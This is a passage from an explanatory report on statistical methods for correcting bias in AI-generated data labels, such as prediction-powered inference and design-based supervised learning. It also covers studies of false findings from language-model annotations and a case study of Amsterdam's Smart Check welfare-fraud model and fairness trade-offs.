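The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended the exception to both in July 2026. The official reasons include the risk that a biased tool for scoring permit or licence applications could keep some groups from getting public services. The law also singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, a loop that can turn one system's errors into the next one's training data.

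An organisation may use sensitive data to find and correct bias only if it can't do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also secure the data, limit who can see it and record why it needed the data. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but the final deal restored the requirement of strict necessity, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The extension is only a permission, and the text states that it creates no duty to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems do have that duty. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same amendment postponed both it and the duty of human oversight to December 2027 for many systems.

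Two of the safeguards could also make audits harder. The organisation can't give other parties access to the sensitive data, which seems to rule out handing it to an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends, if that comes first. A town that fixed its permit software this year would have to collect data on people's ethnicity again next year to find out whether the fix was still working.

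## Can a human-checked sample correct machine-made data?

An auditor who re-enters a random sample of records to look for bias has also collected most of what she needs to correct for it. If people find a condition in 20% of the sampled records and the machine found it in 16.6% of them, the machine's rate for the whole group is probably about 3.4 percentage points too low, so she can add that back. Many statisticians therefore recommend letting the machine enter every record, having people check a random sample, and adjusting totals and comparisons by the measured difference, which doesn't require removing the machine's bias or explaining it.

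A human-checked sample can correct totals computed from machine-made data, but not the individual records. The method is mathematically sound, but it depends on how well people check the sample.

### Why 90% accuracy isn't enough

A: Machine-made data can be more than 90% accurate and still badly distort any analysis that treats it as free of error, as Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. The distortion arises when the errors are correlated with the variables under study. The machine in the earlier two-group example missed 5% of true cases in Group A and 25% in Group B, so it recorded a false gap of four points. A machine that missed 15% in both groups would be just as accurate but would record no gap.

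*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that for an analysis to be unbiased, the machine's errors must average zero for every combination of the variables in it. (A comparison between groups can meet a weaker condition and still be correct, because if the machine understates every group by the same amount, the difference between groups doesn't change even though the totals are wrong.) The paper also found that leading language models often disagree, so two researchers who pick different models may get different results from the same texts.

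Data can contain such errors and still look plausible. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had language models write code to prepare survey data, then ran the same simple regressions on each model's data. Data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the right answer in all six regressions. The worst model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote code that ran without warnings and produced plausible data. But in the regression predicting income at 32, the figure for economic activity changed from −£38.64 to +£10.60, which reversed the finding. The researchers found the error only by comparing the data with the correct version cell by cell.

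### Adding back the difference

The best-known method of correction comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, such as the share of a group with a condition, it is:

corrected average = machine's average over all records + average of (human entry − machine entry) in the checked sample

This method is unbiased. If the true average is T and the machine's average is M, the human entries in a random sample exceed the machine's by T − M on average, and adding that difference to M gives T. This holds however inaccurate the machine is, though the estimates would vary a great deal if it guessed at random.

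The correction requires the checked records to be a random sample from the same set of records. The machine also must not have been trained on them, since it would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regressions and other calculations.

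Suppose people check 1,000 records from Group B. On average, they will find 50 records where the machine missed the condition and 16 where it marked the condition wrongly. The correction is (50 − 16) / 1,000, or 3.4 percentage points, which raises the machine's rate of 16.6% to the true 20%.

A real sample will be a little off. The 95% margin of error is:

±1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the machine's entries / N)

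Here n is the number of checked records and N is the number in the full file. If the file is very large, the second term is close to zero. The difference between the human and machine entries is +1 for 5% of records, −1 for 1.6% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.066 − 0.034² = 0.065 and the margin is 1.6 points. If the auditor used only the 1,000 human entries, the variance would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the margin 2.5 points. She would need to check nearly 2,500 records to reach a margin of 1.6 points without the machine's data.

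To compare the groups, she has to correct each one separately. With 1,000 checks in each group, this reduces the expected gap from four points to zero, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 points using the checks alone. If she pooled the checks and applied the average correction of 1.4 points to both groups, Group A would rise to 22.0% and Group B to 18.0%. The overall total would be right because the groups are the same size, but the false gap would still be four points.

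### How much weight to give the machine

The original method always gives the machine's entries full weight, which is a mistake if they are poor. A later version, known as PPI++, adjusts the weight:

tuned average = human average in the sample + λ × (machine's average over all records − machine's average in the sample)

If the machine marks a smaller share of people in the sample than in the full file, the sample probably contains too few true cases, so the formula raises the human average. The weight λ sets the size of this adjustment. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the machine's entries. When the file is very large, the best value of λ is the covariance between the human and machine entries divided by the variance of the machine's entries.

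*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to calculate all of this from the base rate, the share of true cases the machine catches and its false positive rate. The table applies the paper's formulas to Group B's machine, which catches 75% of true cases and has a false positive rate of 2%, and to the same machine recording a rarer condition.

| With 1,000 checked records | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
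|---|---|---|
| Machine's recorded rate | 16.6% | 3.5% |
| Margin from human checks alone | 2.5 points | 0.87 points |
| Margin with the machine at full weight | 1.6 points | 0.97 points |
| Margin with the tuned weight | 1.5 points | 0.72 points |
| Best weight (λ) | 0.84 | 0.43 |

Tuning the weight given to the machine's labels barely matters for the common condition. Giving them full weight for the rare condition is worse than ignoring them, because most of the people the machine marks as having it don't.

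Chen and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that the machine reduces the number of human checks needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between its entries and the human ones. That comes to 62% for the common condition and 31% for the rare one. A machine that saves an agency work on one kind of record may not save as much on another.

In theory, the tuned method never does worse than human checks alone when the sample is large. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens when it is small. The researcher has to estimate λ from the same few checked records, and a bad estimate can add more error than the machine's entries remove. If both sets of entries follow a bell curve, the tuned method helps only when:

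correlation between human and machine entries > 1 / √(n − 2)

With 20 checked records, the correlation has to exceed 0.24, but with 1,000 it only has to exceed 0.03. Group B's machine has a correlation of 0.78, well above what the auditor with 1,000 checks needs. A hospital that can find only 20 patients who speak a particular language might have a machine whose correlation is below 0.24.

Small samples can also make the results look too precise. In a test on predicted protein structures, Mani and colleagues found that with 20 checked cases, the tuned method's 95% intervals contained the true answer only 87% of the time. Splitting the sample in half and using each half to set the weight for the other prevents this. But each weight is then based on half as many records, so the correlation has to be higher, at least 0.35 for a sample of 20.

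### Correcting a whole analysis

Researchers usually want more than an average. They might ask whether age still predicts a diagnosis after accounting for income and region. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and other colleagues introduced in 2023, handles such questions by correcting the data entry by entry before the analysis. It starts with a prediction of what a person would enter for each record, which can draw on several machines and on other facts in the file. For the checked records, it then adjusts the prediction:

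corrected entry = prediction + (human entry − prediction) / probability of being checked

If people check one record in ten, and the prediction is 0 where the person enters 1, the corrected entry is 0 + 1/0.1 = 10. A real entry can only be 0 or 1, but the corrected one is larger because it also accounts for about nine similar mistakes among the records that nobody checked. Across the whole file, the corrected entries average out to the right answer, and the researcher analyzes them as if they were ordinary data.

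The method is called "design-based" because its validity depends on how the researcher draws the sample, not on how the machine behaves. She can check a larger share of a small group than of a large one, provided she sets the sampling probabilities herself and writes them down.

### Several machines in place of people

Careful checkers can be expensive or hard to find. Egami and Shin propose using three or more imperfect measurements instead, such as the answers of three language models.

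The idea relies on the fact that anyone who knows a machine's error rates can correct its totals. If a share p of Group B has the condition, the machine will mark 0.75p + 0.02(1 − p) of the group. Setting this equal to 16.6% and solving gives:

p = (0.166 − 0.02) / (0.75 − 0.02) = 0.20

Researchers normally need human checks to learn that the machine catches 75% of true cases and wrongly marks 2% of other people. But if three machines enter the same yes-or-no records and their errors are unrelated, researchers can work out these rates without human checks. The machines' entries for each record form one of eight patterns, from three noes to three yeses. The frequencies of the eight patterns must add up to 100%, so they give seven independent facts. There are also seven unknowns to solve for: the true rate, and for each machine the share of true cases it catches and its false positive rate.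 Researchers must also assume that at least one machine enters yes more often for true cases than for others, since otherwise a solution with every yes and no swapped would fit equally well.

The method then rescales each machine's entries:

M = (entry − false positive rate) / (share of true cases caught − false positive rate)

The rescaled entry M averages 1 for people with the condition and 0 for everyone else. For three machines, the method combines the rescaled entries as M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃, which for a true case averages 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. This formula protects against mistakes in the estimated error rates. If a mistake raises the average of M₁ to 1.1, the total is still 1.1 + 1.1 + 1 − 2.2 = 1.

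The method cannot detect mistakes that all the machines share. Suppose all three miss the same people in Group B and wrongly mark the same others. They will agree on every record, so the method will rate them as perfect and 16.6% as correct. Language models learn from much of the same text, so shared mistakes are likely. Egami and Shin allow for errors with a common cause, such as a long or difficult text, if the analysis accounts for that cause. They also suggest using models from different developers, counting several models from one family as a single measurement, and including human annotators even if they are less accurate than the machines, because people tend to make different mistakes.

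With four machines, a researcher has 15 independent facts and only nine unknowns, and can use the six extra facts to test the solution. A poor fit is a warning that the errors may be related, but a good fit doesn't prove that they are unrelated.

Egami and Shin tested the method on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials that experts had already labelled. By the experts' labels, the odds that officials passed a complaint upwards were 65% lower if it alleged wrongdoing at the prefecture level, which is below the province. The table converts the study's estimates into percentage differences in odds. Coverage is how often a 95% interval contained the result from the experts' labels when the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled data.

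| Labels used | Estimated reduction in odds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One language model, uncorrected (three tried) | 32% to 85% | 15% to 57% |
| Three language models combined, no expert labels | 57% | 86% |
| Design-based supervised learning, 500 expert labels | 72% | 98% |

The combined method did far better than any single model, but its intervals contained the answer 86% of the time instead of the intended 95%. In a simulation where the errors were unrelated, it reached 95%. A majority vote among the models is no substitute, because in the same simulation its intervals contained the answer only 2% of the time with three models and 54% with 15. Egami and Shin recommend getting some expert labels when there is serious doubt about the assumption that the errors are unrelated.

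### False findings and missed findings

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of machine-made labels in research. It used 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science datasets. One task was to sort statements in British party manifestos into economically left-wing and right-wing. Eighteen language models did each task with several differently worded instructions and produced 13 million labels.

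The researchers then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and again with each machine's labels, and counted the machine-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one. A *false finding* is a statistically significant difference that appears only with the machine's labels, and a *missed finding* is one that appears only with the human labels.

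| | GPT-4o (best) | Llama 3.2 1B (worst) |
|---|---|---|
| False findings, where people found no difference | 26% | 26% |
| Missed findings, where people found a difference | 32% | 59% |
| Difference in the wrong direction, where people found one | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong conclusions overall | 31% | 50% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so for GPT-4o it is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%. Random labels would have scored about 53%, only slightly worse than the smallest model.

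High accuracy gave little protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure still led to them half the time. Neither the wording of the instructions nor the level of agreement among human annotators explained much of the difference in risk. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%.

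The 31% is not an estimate of the share of published studies that are wrong. About half the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, and researchers might never have tested them. The test also treats results just inside and just outside the threshold as opposites, although two teams of human annotators could easily get results on different sides of it. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones.

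A dishonest researcher could do much worse by choosing among the models and instructions. She could have produced a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, hidden 98% of the real differences and reversed 68% of them. These rates are high partly because anyone who tries about 100 combinations will get some flukes. But she could still have produced a false finding for 70% of the hypotheses when the researchers allowed only the seven best models. A reader who saw only the chosen combination could not tell that she had picked it for its result.

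Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and instructions in advance and report every combination they tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further by proposing that researchers commit to running their instructions on the next model to be released, which they can't have tried yet. Its experiments include models as recent as GPT-5.5.

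Mixing some human labels with the machine's without any correction left the rate of false findings at 30% or more. Formal corrections did much better. One of them has people label the texts the machine seems most likely to get wrong, then adjusts for how those texts were chosen. It brought the rate of false findings down to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the rate of missed findings by as much as 60 percentage points compared with simple mixing.

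A method that reports differences everywhere will rarely miss a real one. In the two-group example, with 100,000 uncorrected records per group, the machine's data would show a false gap of 4.0 points with a margin of error of 0.3. Correcting the gap with 100 checks per group would seldom produce a false alarm, but the margin would be about six points, so a real gap of four points would usually be missed. An agency screening its own software for discrimination might accept more false alarms, because it can follow them up with more checks, while a researcher announcing a discovery should accept more misses.

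Baumann and colleagues also found that using 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, less often than any method that included the machine. In the worked example, by contrast, the machine's records made 1,000 checks as useful as nearly 2,500. That gain depends on machine labels that closely match the human ones and a file much larger than the sample. In several of the tasks Baumann and colleagues studied, 1,000 labels covered more than 40% of the texts, so the machine had little to add.

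### Tests on newer models

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind those of late 2026. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested corrections on labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Qwen3-32B. The models labelled news sentences as fact or opinion, online comments as hate speech or not, and protest events by type. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when Wang and Li used the labels to compare platforms, or regions and years. The "simple correction" is the original method, which gives the machine's labels full weight.

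| | Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | Hate speech, Claude Sonnet 5 | Protests, GPT-5.6 Luna | Protests, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Human labels alone | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Simple correction | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Design-based supervised learning beat human labels alone in all four columns, and for the news sentences and Qwen too. This result is more encouraging than the older ones. The simple correction didn't beat human labels in any column, so the choice of method matters even with a good model.

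In the protest results, the uncorrected labels came closest to the truth. A correction removes the machine's bias but adds sampling error, because it relies on a small sample, here 450 events. If the bias is smaller than the sampling error, leaving the data alone gives a better answer on average. In Group B, the machine's bias was 3.4 points and the correction's typical sampling error was only 0.8, so correcting was clearly right. If the bias had been half a point, correcting would have made the estimate less accurate on average. But a researcher can't know how large the bias is without checking a sample, and she can't get a trustworthy margin of error from uncorrected data.

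Wang and Li also found a cheap way to make the corrected results more precise, which is to keep the probabilities a language model can give for each category, such as 60% opinion and 40% fact. Researchers often keep only the most likely category. Keeping the probabilities improved precision in all nine comparisons. For the news and protest data, at small budgets, the gain was equivalent to 6–12% of the human labels.

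Wang and Li measured the size of errors, not how often they led to a wrong conclusion, so their results can't be used to update the 31% figure. That rate is probably lower for current models, since it fell as models became more capable, but the improvement shrank among the larger models.

### The records are still wrong

Correcting Group B's rate from 16.6% to 20% leaves most of the errors in individual records. If the group has 100,000 members, the machine has missed 5,000 true cases and wrongly marked 1,600 people. Checking 1,000 records will fix about 66 of those 6,600 errors. A health department can now give the group the right budget, but a patient whose diagnosis is missing will still not get a reminder about her next appointment. Correct totals would not have helped anyone who received a false Robodebt notice either.

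*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes another method, which corrects the records themselves. An agency first sets a limit on errors, for example that no more than 5% of entries may be wrong. The machine gives each entry an uncertainty score. Experts check a random sample to estimate how many errors would remain if the agency accepted every entry below a given score. The agency then picks a cutoff that keeps the file within its limit with, say, 95% probability, and experts re-enter everything above the cutoff.

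The guarantee applies to the whole file, not to each group in it. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 records belong to a minority, and the machine gets 3,000 of them wrong with low uncertainty scores. The error rate is 3% for the file, which is within the limit, but 60% for the minority. Candès and colleagues suggest adjusting the uncertainty scores separately for each group, mainly to avoid wasting experts' time where the scores are too high. That should help here too, but an agency that wants to protect a small group would do better to set a separate limit for it. Even then, the guarantee doesn't identify which of the remaining entries are wrong.

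All these corrections, except the one that replaces people with several machines, also treat the human entries as the truth. Wang and Li point out that such corrections can't remove a systematic error in the human labels. Suppose the checkers unmark all 16 people the machine wrongly marked in a sample of 1,000 but, because of automation bias, notice only half of the 50 it missed. The correction then shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9, and the corrected rate is 17.5%.

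If the checkers share the machine's bias and overlook all 50, the correction makes the estimate worse. They remove the 16 false positives and add nothing, so the estimate falls from the machine's 16.6% to 15.0%, further from the true 20%. The margin of error also falls, from 1.6 points to 0.8, because the checkers now agree with the machine more often.

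## Does removing one bias add another?

Correcting totals with a human-checked sample doesn't change the machine, so an agency that uses individual records to decide whom to investigate has to make the machine fairer. Amsterdam tried this with a welfare system called Smart Check. The city tested the software, found bias and corrected it, but different biases appeared when the city used it on real applicants.

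### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and can pass suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators may request bank statements, call the applicant in or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to replace the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of the applications it investigated.

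Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex and nationality, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It also dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

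According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, when an application was flagged, one employee would check whether it really needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases had been worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation.

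The city judged fairness by the false positive share (wrong flags divided by everyone in the group). Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does harm and wanted to spread that harm evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was mainly about efficiency.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals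 more often.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the bias against non-Western applicants by changing how much each past case counted in training. In the usual version of this method, a case's weight is the number of cases that would have the same combination of nationality and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the number that actually do. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 past cases.

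| Category | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

After weighting, half the cases in each group count as worth investigating, so any input that mainly reveals nationality becomes less useful to the model. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in the table, and in testing the false positive share became almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants.

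Reweighting treats prejudice and real differences alike. It would move the data closer to the truth if past investigators had judged non-Western applicants too harshly, but further away if those applicants really had made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch.

### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

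Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the pilot's results broken down by group, found that investigations increased while the chance that one uncovered a problem barely changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker results from the same months to compare it with. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because it gives more detail.

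The cutoff was probably too low. A model trained on data in which half the cases are worth investigating will overestimate the risk when such cases are rarer. For example, if its scores were accurate for the training data but only 10% of live applications were worth investigating, an application scored 0.56 would have about a 12% chance of being worth investigating. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27, but the odds for a typical case have fallen from 1 to 1/9, so the true odds are 1.27/9 = 0.14. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low cutoff doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

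Chance might explain some of it. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. If the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would still appear in about one in 13 pilots. The city's evaluation described the bias analysis as inconclusive.

The pilot's bias matched the caseworkers' old bias against women and Dutch nationals, but nobody has established why. The model may have learned the caseworkers' habits, although the first version was trained on the same investigations and made the opposite mistakes. City staff also decided which of the pilot's flags were wrong, so their habits could have affected the count of wrong flags instead.

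In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The team had wanted about another year to improve the model.

### How outsiders tested it

The public knows this much because the city let journalists examine the system. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city immediately handed over the code and documents in response to a public records request. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Those totals were enough to compare groups by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, before and after reweighting.

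The journalists had to trust the city, because it was testing its own system, and Chinese cities had shown how an interested party can influence a measurement. The journalists saw no sign of altered numbers, and the results largely agreed with internal reports. However, the city couldn't recreate how it had originally split the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

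Even so, outsiders learned far more about Smart Check than they usually do about such systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of the AI that public bodies use are still comparatively rare. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

### Four measures of the same model

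The results for the first version, before reweighting, look very different depending on how one measures them.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model was much more likely to flag an applicant with nothing wrong in her application if she wasn't Dutch. But among the people it flagged, a larger share of the Dutch had been flagged wrongly.

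Both can be true because the measures are linked. Let p be the base rate, here the share of a group's applications that are worth investigating. Let c be the share of those applications that the model catches, and d the false discovery rate. In a group of N people, the model makes N × p × c correct flags. For each correct flag it makes d/(1 − d) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people with nothing wrong gives:

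false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × c

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an equivalent formula to explain a dispute over criminal risk scores.

Amsterdam's figures are enough to work out the base rates. Smart Check wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, which was 43.88% of those with nothing wrong. People with nothing wrong therefore made up 17.68/43.88 = 40.3% of the group, and the base rate was 59.7%. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives a base rate of 47.0%. The model caught 59.2% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating and 44.4% of the Dutch ones. Putting these numbers into the formula reproduces the false positive rates:

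- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9%
- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.9%

Now suppose the city had made the model catch 50% of true cases in both groups, with a false discovery rate of 36% in both. The formula gives a false positive rate of 42% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones. The false positive rates differ only because the groups' base rates differ.

Those base rates depend on what investigators chose to investigate. If they were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, some of the 13-point difference isn't real, and the formula would show only that the recorded figures are consistent with each other.

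Chouldechova studied COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Because of this difference, even if the label were equally reliable for both groups and applied to the same share of reoffenders in each, Black defendants who didn't reoffend would be about 1.6 times as likely as White ones to be labelled high risk. The rest of the gap came from the software labelling a larger share of Black reoffenders high risk.

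### What the theorems rule out

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The first is calibration, meaning that among people given a 30% risk, for example, 30% in each group are true cases. The second is that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-cases do too. Neither a person nor software can assign scores that meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

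A short calculation shows why. Suppose true cases score x on average in both groups, and everyone else scores y. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

px + (1 − p)y = p

This equation can hold for two different values of p only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the scores are never wrong.

Such theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, but a model with large gaps on every measure can still improve on all of them. People often take the theorems to mean more than this. Lighthouse Reports, for example, compares Amsterdam's efforts to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

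Here is a hypothetical model for Amsterdam's applicants, with the same base rates as before.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Gap (points) | Gap in Amsterdam's first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 31.2% | 30.3% | 0.9 | 18.5 |
| False positive share | 10.3% | 11.5% | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| False positive rate | 25.6% | 21.7% | 3.9 | 18.0 |
| False discovery rate | 33.0% | 38.0% | 4.9 | 6.3 |
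| Share of true cases caught | 35.0% | 40.0% | 5.0 | 14.8 |

Every gap is smaller than in the first model and no larger than five points. But the model catches fewer true cases in both groups, particularly among non-Dutch applicants. A city might accept that in return for fewer needless investigations.

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues examined how often such compromises exist. They allowed gaps between groups of up to five percentage points in the false positive rate, the share of true cases missed and the share of flags that are correct. Many combinations met all three limits when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points, as Amsterdam's did.

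Results on real data were mixed. Acceptable selections existed across most of the range tested for a Ukrainian maths exam on which rural and urban pupils' base rates differed by 12 points, but none existed for a German exam with an 18-point difference. Bell and colleagues also searched for these selections using the true outcomes, which a city doesn't have when an application arrives. Their work shows that a fair enough model may exist, but not how to find it without those outcomes.

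Passing several tests doesn't prove that a system is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of fairness tests of a common kind and still fail another. They also found that approximate fairness is possible, but that it reduces predictive power more as the difference in base rates grows.

### Where the new biases came from

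Some of Amsterdam's trouble came from a conflict between two measures of bias. Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in false discovery rates. The model probably became less likely to flag non-Dutch applicants, so those it still flagged were stronger cases. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, and this would have widened the difference. More data wouldn't remove the conflict, so the city had to decide which gap mattered more.

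The harm to parents had a different cause. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. Reweighting changes how much a model relies on each input. If the model came to rely less on the number of addresses and more on housing, for instance, families could get higher scores, although nobody has shown that this happened. The city later said its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Correcting for nationality doesn't inevitably harm parents, and the city could have found this problem by checking for it.

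Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might still leave the model unfair to migrant women, for example, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible because the groups get too small. Eight yes-or-no characteristics combine in 256 ways, so 1,600 applicants would average about six per combination. A city therefore has to choose in advance which groups to check, and asking benefit recipients who is likely to be harmed would be a sensible start.

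The reversal between men and women looks like a change between testing and live use. The city never corrected for sex. In testing, the reweighted model still put men at a disadvantage, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged women more often. The applicants may have changed, the staff judging the flags may have applied different standards, or one of the results may have been due to chance. Adjusting the old training data could not have ruled out all three.

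Continuous monitoring can at least reveal such a change sooner. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a monitor that adds up how far the gap between groups exceeds 11 percentage points in each period, and raises an alert when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 14 points would add three each period and trigger an alert in the fourth. The changes were simulated, so the test doesn't measure how often real systems drift. Narla's monitor tracks only how many people a system flags in each group. Amsterdam's measure would have taken longer to track because staff would have had to establish which flags were wrong.

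### How often corrections backfire

Narla also tested a common correction on data from courts, lenders, schools and other settings. The correction leaves the model unchanged but gives each group its own cutoff, with the aim of flagging an equal share of each group.

The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 tests where the shares had differed by more than 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than 5. The widened gaps were still small, at 3.1 points or less, so this result is not a strong argument against correcting a system that is already nearly fair.

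Most of the failures in the first set came from the way Narla measured the gap. The COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant, so that person alone could set the highest or lowest rate. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 tests. The remaining failure disappeared when the cutoffs came from data the model hadn't been trained on. Some of the tests reused the same law school data. The results suggest that this correction usually narrows a large gap when the groups are big enough to measure.

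### Equality by making some people worse off

One of Narla's apparent successes was correcting a loan-default model that flagged borrowers in the lowest income group 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the correction, the rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would turn away far more poor borrowers than before. The fairness rule may not be responsible for the whole increase, because Narla also changed how the cutoffs balanced the two kinds of error and didn't test that change on its own.

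In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to describe making groups equal by treating the better-off group worse without helping anyone else. They argue that many fairness methods encourage this by measuring only the difference between groups. Amsterdam could have met its own target by wrongly flagging another 40 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, which would have equalized the false positive share without helping any non-Dutch applicant.

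Suppose medical software finds 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 70% in another. A developer could equalise the rates at 75%, but for every 100 patients with cancer in each group, the software would miss 15 more in the first and find only five more in the second. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard instead. If the software had to find at least 80% of cancers in every group, the developer would have to improve results for the second group and would have no reason to worsen them for the first. That might cause more false alarms in the second group, and the developer would have to decide how many were acceptable.

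A statistician may want equal errors even if that makes one group's records less accurate. If the machine in the earlier two-group example missed as many true cases in Group A as in Group B, the false difference between the groups would disappear. But another 40 people in every 1,000 in Group A would have a condition missing from their records. Correcting the comparison with a human-checked sample avoids these extra omissions.

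### Better models and better data

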